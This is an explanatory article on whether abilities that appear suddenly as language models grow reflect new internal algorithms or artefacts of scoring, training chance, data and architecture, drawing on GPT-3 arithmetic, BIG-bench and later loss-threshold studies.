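# Sudden capability gains with scale, and whether they reflect new algorithms in the network

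## What is claimed when a capability appears suddenly with scale

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. As developers make these networks bigger, their average prediction error falls smoothly and fairly predictably. But performance on some tasks stays near zero across a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply, and researchers disagree about why. Some propose that the larger network uses an algorithm that the smaller ones lacked. Others attribute the jump to how the tests are scored, to luck in training, or to the training data and network design.

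The standard example is arithmetic in OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight versions of it, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. They tested these "few-shot", meaning that the prompt held some worked examples followed by a new problem, and the model's weights stayed fixed. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. However, Brown and colleagues found that performance improved fairly smoothly with size on most tasks, including most of their word-unscrambling puzzles.

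The largest model in that series has more than thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest, with no model in between, so the results cannot show whether accuracy jumped at one size or rose steadily across the gap. The size at which the ability seems to appear also depends on how much accuracy one requires. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) says three-digit addition and subtraction emerged in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where scores first rise clearly above chance. Someone who required usable accuracy would have said 175 billion.

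Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of one. Loss is the error that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation, which rarely change independently. The GPT-3 models were all trained on the same amount of text, so computation rose with the number of parameters.

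Loss falls with scale roughly as a power law, such as L = a·N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and researchers fit a and α to measurements. Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies the loss by the same factor, which would be about 0.79 if α were 0.1, whether the model started at a million parameters or ten billion. The trend on such a curve doesn't change at any particular size. Wei and colleagues cite scaling curves for loss that span more than seven orders of magnitude.

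GPT-3, like most current language models, is a transformer. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the network's internal representation of every token. Each layer contains attention heads, and each head draws information from earlier positions in the text according to a set of weights called its attention pattern. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers with 40 heads each, and the largest has 96 layers with 96 heads each. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing only the seed produces a different network.

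### Two meanings of emergence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. They expected better data or training methods to lower this threshold, and did not claim that it was fixed for a given ability.

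CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that the short form of Wei and colleagues' definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although their paper's argument depends on both. Taken literally, the definition would cover an ability that accumulated in small steps, as a professional basketball player's skills do from childhood. Wei and colleagues did not mean to include such gradual gains. They treat small improvements that compound as something that can look like emergence under a crude measure.

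Machine learning borrowed the word "emergence" from other fields. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that an increase in quantity can change the kind of behaviour a system shows. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to machine learning in a blog post, where, as CSET reports, he defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". Wei and colleagues adapted their definition from his. The older idea does not require a sharp threshold. It covers gradual changes, such as the division of labour increasing as a population grows, as well as sudden ones, such as a mass of uranium going critical.

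Krakauer and colleagues, writing from complexity science, object that the machine-learning use of "emergence" misses the main point. They argue that emergence requires a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. In fluid dynamics, their main example, an engineer who knows a fluid's pressure and total mass can ignore the position of every molecule. The equivalent for a language model would be a small set of internal variables that predict what the network does without reference to individual weights. A jump in accuracy is a change in outward behaviour and does not show whether the network has reorganised internally in this way. They also distrust the analogy with melting or boiling, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" stands for an enormous body of interdependent text and parameters.

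If an internal program works only when complete, and its last part appears once the network reaches a certain size, performance would jump at that size. Krakauer and colleagues would still not call the jump emergent, so a larger network could use a new algorithm without meeting their standard for emergence. Meeting that standard does not require a jump either. They cite a transformer of a single size, trained on moves in the board game Othello, that seemed to have formed a compact internal model of the board.

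Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite side, arguing that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics and biology, because they belong to the whole network and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. He thinks the arguments over measurement miss this. They may, but his reasoning applies equally to a small network that recognises cats. CSET likewise describes every ability of a trained network as emergent in the complex-systems sense. If that is right, calling an ability emergent does not explain why addition improved so much between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

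### What would count as an algorithm

An "algorithm" in a language model here means a learned procedure that researchers could recover from the weights. It is a fixed series of steps, carried out by identifiable parts of the network, that gives the right answer across a whole class of inputs, including inputs absent from the training data. Together, those parts are called a circuit. School addition is an example of such a procedure. It requires the sum of any two digits, with or without a carry (200 cases), and a rule for passing the carry to the next column.

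A lookup table could produce the same answers without a procedure. For two numbers between 100 and 999, it would need 810,000 entries, and it couldn't answer for any pair it lacked. A collection of rough rules falls between a table and a procedure. One part of the network might estimate the size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the combination is right often enough to score well. The Othello network is a disputed example. Krakauer and colleagues note a later study that found a large "bag of heuristics" where others had seen a model of the board.

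The difference matters because a table or a collection of rules grows one piece at a time, so accuracy should improve gradually with either. A procedure can fail badly when one step is missing, but adding that step need not take accuracy from zero to 100%. A network that added every column correctly but never carried would still get about 30% of random three-digit sums right, because in that share neither the units nor the tens produce a carry. The 13-billion-parameter model got only 8% right, so it was missing more than the carry.

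Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17. They found 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems. Wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation. The search is evidence that GPT-3 was not simply recalling whole problems, although it covered only two ways of writing them. The carrying errors are weaker evidence, because a network that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistakes.

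Other findings fit less well with the idea that models learn a full algorithm. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) collects results in which models do better at arithmetic when the particular numbers are more common in ordinary text, which should not affect a general procedure. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested addition because a capable model was expected to learn general rules for it, and concluded that Gemma-2-2b, a model of about two billion parameters, had not. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), however, found an orderly structure, with separate pathways for separate digit positions, even in models whose tokens can hold three digits at once. A model could score highly on sums with any of these arrangements, so telling them apart requires examining the network.

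### Representable, learnable, learned

An algorithm is representable in a network of a given size if some setting of the weights carries it out. It is learnable if training on the given data, with the given budget and optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), is reasonably likely to find and keep such a setting. It is learned if the particular network being studied has it.

These three claims require different kinds of evidence. A single small network that performs the algorithm proves that a network of that size can represent it. A hundred failed training runs prove only that the algorithm is hard to learn under those conditions. Showing that a network cannot represent the algorithm requires a mathematical argument about the architecture.

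Addition illustrates the asymmetry. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a copy of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, trained further on sums with the numbers broken into digits. Calculon reached high accuracy on four- and five-digit problems where GPT-3 did poorly. Wei and colleagues list an even smaller case, in which training on written intermediate steps began to help models with eight-digit addition at about 40 million parameters. But separate digits make the input easier to use, and written steps divide the work, so neither result shows that a small network could give the whole answer at once from ordinary text.

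*Modular Arithmetic* reports that three general models newer than GPT-3, with seven to nine billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic, scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. This suggests that GPT-3's threshold is not the minimum size a model needs to do addition.

### The new-algorithm hypothesis in two versions

The new-algorithm hypothesis is that a jump occurs because a larger network can use an algorithm that smaller ones could not. "Could not" can be read in two ways, which have different consequences.

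In the strong version, no setting of a smaller network's weights can carry out the algorithm. Wei and colleagues gave an early argument for this. If a task takes l sequential steps, a network may need a number of layers at least proportional to l, and a shallower one would fail however long it trained. The argument is reasonable for long chains of reasoning, but it hardly explains sudden gains in three-digit addition, which takes three column sums and two carries, because even the smallest GPT-3 model had 12 layers. Wei and colleagues also suggest that a model needs enough parameters to store the facts that some questions ask for. That limit on memory involves no new algorithm, and one would expect scores to rise gradually as more facts fit.

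In the weak version, the smaller network could carry out the algorithm, but training does not produce it, or produces it and then loses it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. It used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size using different random seeds. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated string. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. Since some small networks learned the task, networks of that size could represent it, and additional parameters changed the chance and speed of learning it.

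In the same experiment, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy of a model saved before the ability appeared and imposed the next copy's attention patterns on 16 of its attention heads. Most of the ability appeared immediately. The model evidently already had the rest of what the ability required, and in this case had newly learned to attend to the right earlier tokens.

The weak version can fit almost any result, since there is always some reason why training failed. To be testable, it has to include the claim that networks that succeed contain a working circuit missing from those that fail.

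### The rival explanations

The most sweeping alternative explanation is that scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden. An exact-match score gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so if a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of getting a four-token answer right rises from 6% to 66%, and the chance for a ten-token answer rises from 0.1% to 35%. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) relates this to model size, S: if the negative logarithm of the chance of a correct answer is proportional to n·S^(−α), a smooth power law for single tokens becomes an S-shaped curve for whole answers, and the curve is steeper for longer answers.

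In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that on six tasks, loss on the correct answers improved at model sizes where the usual scores were still flat. They called scoring at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer without errors. A Stanford group later proposed replacement measures that improve smoothly with scale, but CSET raises the practical concern that researchers devised them after seeing the jumps.

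A smooth curve is an average over many problems, so a large number of small sudden changes at different model sizes would produce much the same shape as gradual change. The curve therefore doesn't establish that the model changed gradually and only the score was abrupt, though that is the natural reading.

Chance differences between training runs could also explain a sudden jump. OpenAI reported results for only one GPT-3 model at each size. Suppose the probability of learning an ability is 20% at one size and 90% at the next size tested. A single run at each would show a failure and then a success 72% of the time, which would look like a sharp threshold even though only the probability had changed. Unlike in the scoring explanation, the successful networks really have learned something. This explanation is close to the weak version of the new-algorithm hypothesis, and the two differ mainly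 over whether the size at which the jump appears is meaningful.

Common and rare patterns in the training data compete for a small network's limited capacity. Training reduces loss fastest by fitting the common patterns, so a rare skill may appear only in networks with capacity to spare. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a Google model, did better than chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks at which two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, had failed. They give better data and differences in design, including the way PaLM splits numbers into digits, as possible reasons, but nobody has separated the effects of the two.

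Changing the architecture alone can change the scale at which a capability appears. On an artificial task that requires attention to a few scattered positions, Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads helped, while making each head larger soon stopped helping. But it can also be a mistake to blame the architecture for a failure. When GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suspected the design or the training objective. Wei and colleagues observe that PaLM later passed with 540 billion parameters, without the major changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. The optimiser is another possible cause, since one rule for updating the weights may reach a solution that another misses.

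Several of these claims can be true of the same jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, attributes many reported jumps partly to the choice of measure or to combining different tasks in one score, but accepts that some are real transitions. It describes emergence in transformers as often being a competition among algorithms, including memorisation.

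Four tests help distinguish the explanations. Those in the last three rows of the table are reasons an algorithm might be hard to learn, so any of them could be true alongside the weak version.

| Explanation | Rescore with a continuous measure | Repeat the run with new seeds | Train a small model specially | Inspect the network before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm, strong version | A break remains at the threshold size | Every run below the threshold fails | It still fails, whatever the data or budget | No small model has the full circuit |
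| New algorithm, weak version | A break may remain, blurred by averaging | Small models succeed rarely, large ones often | It can succeed | Successful models have a circuit that failures lack |
| Scoring | The jump becomes a smooth rise | Runs of one size score much alike | Small gains per token raise the score steeply | The same machinery at every size, more accurate in large models |
| Chance between runs | Results at one size still fall into two clusters | The apparent threshold moves | More attempts suffice, without special data | The circuit follows success, at any size |
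| Competition within the data | No firm prediction | New seeds alone change little | It succeeds when the skill is more common in the data | Small models devote their parts to commoner patterns |
| Architecture | No firm prediction | New seeds alone change little | It succeeds with a changed design of similar size | The old design lacks a part that the new one forms |
| Optimiser | No firm prediction | New seeds may help a little | It succeeds with the same data and design | The circuit is absent or half formed under the old rule |

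## Jumps in benchmark results, and how much the scoring explains

Researchers found most of the jumps behind this debate in models from 2020 to 2022. The scores are out of date, since general models with under ten billion parameters now do simple addition almost perfectly. But the results still matter to the debate because the models' developers trained the same design at several sizes and disclosed those sizes.

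### The published jumps

Brown and colleagues gave every GPT-3 model 2,000 random problems for each arithmetic task and counted only exact answers as correct. The table shows accuracy for the two largest models. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contained no worked examples. The largest model's scores are those listed in *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022).

| Task | 13 billion parameters, few-shot | 175 billion, few-shot | 175 billion, zero-shot |
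|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.4% | 34.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% | 48.3% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | 25.5% | 4.0% |
| Five-digit addition | under 10% | 9.3% | 0.65% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% | 19.8% |

The prompt alone makes a large difference to the score. The same 175-billion-parameter network got 34% of three-digit sums right with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80% with many. So a few-shot score measures skill at using examples as well as at addition, and a larger network may be better at either. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparing prompt formats before attributing an ability to the trained model. In this case the jump doesn't depend on the examples, because Brown and colleagues found that the largest model did much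 better without examples than every smaller model did with them.

Wei and colleagues collected similar results from several model families. The table below lists some of these results, with the number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used in training.

| Ability | Model family | Smallest size that succeeded | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
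| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
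| Gains from writing out reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word keeps its meaning (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%. Models with about ten billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models did much better. The thresholds in the table are less precise than they look. For example, Gopher's threshold is 280 billion because the next smaller Gopher model had 7.1 billion parameters, so there are no Gopher results at the sizes where Chinchilla succeeded.

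In most rows the successful model is the largest of its family, so the evidence for each of those jumps is a single network. Other groups also quickly lowered some of the thresholds. Wei and colleagues report that training on written instructions made one family of models worse at eight billion parameters or fewer and better at around 100 billion. Another team soon got the benefit with smaller models of a different design.

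### Measuring how sudden a rise is

Whether a rise looks sudden is partly a matter of judgement, and BIG-bench offered a way to put a number on it. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2023) introduced this collection of 204 tasks, to which 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed. Its two measures are "breakthroughness" and "linearity", and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also sets out the formulas. Put a family's scores on one task in order of model size, y₁, y₂ and so on. Let R be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to the larger of the two models. Then:

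breakthroughness = R / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

linearity = R / √(mean of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

Suppose five models score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60. Every step is 15, so both measures equal 4. If the scores are instead 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60, the median step is 1 and breakthroughness rises to 60. The one large step dominates the mean, so linearity drops to about 2.

Breakthroughness is sensitive to small variations in the failing models' scores. With scores of 0, 3, 0, 3 and 60, it falls to 20, although the leap is much the same. The formula also ignores how far apart the models are in size. If the fifth model is thirteen times larger than the fourth, as with GPT-3, a steady rise across that gap gives the same result as a sudden leap.

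*Beyond the Imitation Game* reports that tasks on which performance jumps suddenly with scale often have multiple steps or components, or brittle measures of success. A brittle measure would make the jump an artefact of the scoring, but a jump on a task with multiple steps may still be real, because a person who wants the whole task done gains nothing from a model that does half of it.

### How exact scoring produces a jump

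In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the point about brittle measures into a general objection. They argued that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure, while the models' outputs improve smoothly. They assume that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters. If the loss on a token is ℓ, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ), which approaches 1 smoothly as ℓ falls. The probability of an exact match is the product of these token probabilities, as described earlier.

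For a ten-token answer, if errors are independent, the numbers are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points. Someone who looked only at the exact-match score would conclude that most of the learning happened late, even though most of the errors had gone by then.

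Small tests make this worse. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets one answer in 1,024 right, so on a test of 200 questions it will score zero about four times out of five. The researcher would then record the ability as absent, even though the model occasionally answers correctly.

Multiple-choice questions have short answers, so the multiplication does not apply, but their scoring has a threshold. The model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a two-option question, the score stays at 0 as the correct option's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.49, then changes to 1 when the probability reaches 0.51. This explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump in the average over thousands, because the average jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. If the questions differ widely in difficulty, they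 will cross at different sizes and the average will rise gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models publicly available in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer grew longer, as their explanation predicts.

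This is good evidence that GPT-3's small models had some ability at arithmetic, but weaker evidence that nothing new happened in the large one. There are only four data points, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next, so many curves would fit, including one with a jump between those two sizes. Edit distance also gives credit for digits that a network gets right by rough rules. A network could learn such rules gradually and then acquire a proper procedure, and there might be no sharp break in its edit distance.

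GPT-3's three-digit addition scores allow a rough check of how much the multiplication explains. If the loss on the answer follows a power law, −ln A should fall as N^(−α), where A is accuracy and N is the number of parameters. Accuracy was 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, so −ln A was 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. This implies an α of about 0.8 between 6 and 13 billion parameters and about 0.9 between 13 and 175 billion. One smooth power law therefore comes close to fitting all three scores, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, although three rounded figures are weak evidence.

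But the exponent is far too large for the usual trend in average loss. If α had been 0.1, which is closer to that trend, accuracy would have risen from 8% to only about 14% at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's predictions of sums must have improved much faster than its predictions of text in general. Exact scoring made that improvement look more sudden than it was, but it doesn't explain why the improvement was so fast.

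Multiplying per-column accuracies does not explain the scores on longer sums either. If each column had the same chance of being right, 80% on three-digit sums would imply about 75% on four digits and 70% on five, but GPT-3 scored 25.5% and 9.3%. Part of the shortfall may arise because its tokens often hold several digits and so do not line up with columns. Still, a network that had learned one rule for adding and carrying and applied it to every column should not have got so much worse with one more digit.

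### The evidence from BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most other model families, so they analysed published BIG-bench results. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 measures showed possible jumps by the breakthroughness formula. The 2022 survey's lead author had marked jumps by hand, and more than 92% of these occurred under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence if most BIG-bench results came from exact match and multiple choice, because most jumps would then appear under those two measures whatever caused them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the jumps did not show up under the alternatives.

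They also warn that BIG-bench offers many chances to find a jump. It has at least 220 tasks by their count, with about 40 measures per task and about ten model families, which gives some 88,000 combinations. Some of these would look like jumps by luck alone, so a survey that collects the striking ones will overstate how common jumps are.

In a third set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. Small networks trained to reconstruct photographs improved smoothly in average error as they grew, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when success required several correct classifications in a row. These experiments show that scoring is enough to produce a jump,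 but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Tasks that need every part to work

Exact scoring is often appropriate, because a program with one wrong line may not run and a nearly correct sum is still wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this objection to forecasting with smooth measures. Adoption depends on whether a model can complete a task, which all-or-nothing scores measure, and it is unclear whether anyone can predict those scores from a smoother measure. Some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious smooth measure. The paper also shares CSET's concern about hindsight.

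Success rates multiply across skills just as they do across tokens in the ten-token example. To solve a maths word problem, a model has to pick out the quantities, choose the operations, calculate, and give the result that the question asked for. If it does each of these correctly 60% of the time, independently, it solves 13% of problems. If each rate rises to 90%, it solves 66%. This large gain requires only gradual improvement in each skill, and no new algorithm. Okawa and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2023 for image generators that seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to combine familiar attributes in new ways.

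A missing skill can produce almost the same result. Suppose three of the four skills already succeed 95% of the time and the fourth never does, so the model solves no problems. If a larger model succeeds at the fourth skill 90% of the time, it solves 77% of them. Here the jump does mark something new in the network, but a researcher would have to test each skill separately to distinguish this case from the gradual one, because the score on whole problems looks much the same in both.

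Giving partial credit for the final answer does not always smooth out a jump. When each step depends on the result of the one before, an early error carries through to the end, and the final answer may be no closer to the truth than a guess. A smooth measure of the final answer would then stay flat until all the early steps had become reliable. So a jump that remains under a smooth measure can still come from gradual improvement in several skills.

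### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The most thorough reply was *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, varying the number of parameters and the length of training but keeping the architecture, the text and the way of splitting it into tokens the same. They then compared each model's score on 12 tests in English and Chinese with its loss on the training text.

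Scores on eight of the tests, including those of general knowledge and reading comprehension, improved from the start as loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of exams in Chinese), GSM8K (school maths problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, as a geometric average.

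Du and colleagues repeated the two exam tests with two continuous measures. The first was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which also stayed flat until the threshold. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower scores are better.

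The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option test, a model that always answers A with full confidence gets an average score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, so the score can halve without the model learning anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 indicates knowledge, and on MMLU and C-Eval the models' scores fell below 0.75 at the same loss where accuracy began to rise. Du and colleagues think the same mistake affects the LaMDA result. If the published scores were averages over the options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown.

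A similar problem affects what Wei and colleagues found, that loss on the correct answers improved while the usual scores were still flat. Du and colleagues cite work in which the wrong options became more probable along with the right ones for most of training. A model that learns what exam answers look like will give all four options higher probabilities and still be unable to choose among them. So on multiple-choice tests, a smooth improvement in the correct answer's loss is poor evidence that the ability was improving before the scores rose.

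Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat until loss falls to a certain level, then climb gradually as it continues to fall. Their result shows that improvement on a test can have a real starting point, but not that performance jumps once the model reaches it.

Other evidence supports this. For example, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that successes and failures in repeated training runs on addition still formed two clusters under a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not others. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. However, these changes were observed within single training runs, so they concern abrupt learning in one model and provide little evidence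 about differences between model sizes. According to the review, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

### What a shared loss threshold says about size

Du and colleagues report that models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all began to improve on the tests at the same loss, and that their scores then followed the same curve. At a given loss, the larger models did not score noticeably better than the smaller ones.

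With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of size would remove and N₀ is a constant. If an ability starts at a loss of η, one can solve for the size at which it starts:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.3, and a model with one billion parameters finishes training at a loss of 2.4. Its avoidable loss is 0.7. Reaching 2.2 requires cutting that to 0.5, which takes about three times as many parameters. In a series of models trained on this amount of text, the ability would seem to require about three billion parameters. But training the smaller model on more text could also lower its loss to 2.2.

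In the experiments, several 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on at most 500 billion tokens stayed near chance on the four harder tests, as did six-billion-parameter models trained on up to 250 billion. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens followed the common curve past the threshold. Du and colleagues also point to Meta's LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. GPT-3 models with about 13 billion parameters had done no better than guessing.

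These results count heavily against the strong version of the new-algorithm hypothesis for these tests. If a 32-billion-parameter network could use an algorithm that mattered for MMLU and that no 1.5-billion-parameter network can represent, it should have scored higher at equal loss, but it did not. The results don't show whether some smaller size is too small, because no model with a billion parameters or fewer reached the threshold.

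These results are compatible with the weak version, in which size affects what training finds. A larger network needs less text to reach a given loss, so it reaches a lower loss on the same amount of text. Something new might form in a network of any size when its loss falls to about 2.2. But loss only indicates how far training has progressed. Thousands of things change in a model as its loss falls, and knowing the loss at which an ability starts does not identify which of those changes the ability needed.

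The four tests share a threshold, which is odd because they cover law questions, Chinese exams and school maths in two languages. Four separate algorithms are unlikely to have formed at the same moment by coincidence. It seems more likely that the tests have a common requirement. The prompt format is probably not that requirement, because a reading-comprehension test with worked examples and multiple-choice questions improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder, which may be true but does not explain why difficulty should produce a flat stretch.

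The threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Du and colleagues found that published results for LLaMA and Pythia also followed common curves on easier tests. The exception was the largest LLaMA model, which early in training did worse than smaller ones at the same loss. Du and colleagues could not confirm the threshold with either family, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released copies of LLaMA from partway through training.

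### How often results follow a predictable curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had fitted smooth curves to test results. They counted a task as predictable if its score followed a simple formula, y = a·e^(cx) + b, where y is the score and x measures the model's error on a separate sample of text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, did. This weakens the case for treating jumps as exceptions that need a special explanation.

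Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks by how performance changed with scale: it got worse, rose and then fell (or the reverse), varied too noisily to fit, showed no trend, or jumped after staying flat. Only the last group resembles what Wei and colleagues described. The 39% therefore shows that smooth, predictable improvement on a single test is less common than the smooth fall in loss might suggest, but it is not an estimate of how many abilities depend on a new algorithm.

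Some irregular curves also became regular when other researchers ran the same test. Ten tasks appeared in both that study and a second one, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose curves differed between the two. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores went up and down in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The studies used different model architectures, task wordings and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study seemed to show no trend because its models, which had between 20 million and one billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of loss for the trend to be visible.

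When researchers plot performance against loss, the result can also depend on the text they use to measure loss. The training collections in the first study included two large sets of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question test, RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, while C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code. A claim such as "this ability appears at this loss" is therefore incomplete without the text on which the researcher measured the loss. This does not undermine the comparison by Du and colleagues, who used one collection of text throughout.

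Lourie and colleagues used models from only two projects and acknowledge that better techniques for measuring and fitting the curves might overcome these difficulties. Still, their results make it risky to infer a change inside the network from the shape of one published curve, because changing the number of answer options can change that shape.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The most striking recent rise is on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation, the best AI score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up.

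Plotted over time, this looks like a jump of the kind Wei and colleagues described. Nobody outside the companies can plot it against model size, because neither company has disclosed these models' parameter counts. The best score also moved from one developer's model to another's, and the training data, training methods and tools changed between models. Any of these changes could explain the rise, with or without an increase in scale.

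GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one set-up and 99.9% on another on the same day. The difference lay in the harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. A harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, runs outside tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and the higher one came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

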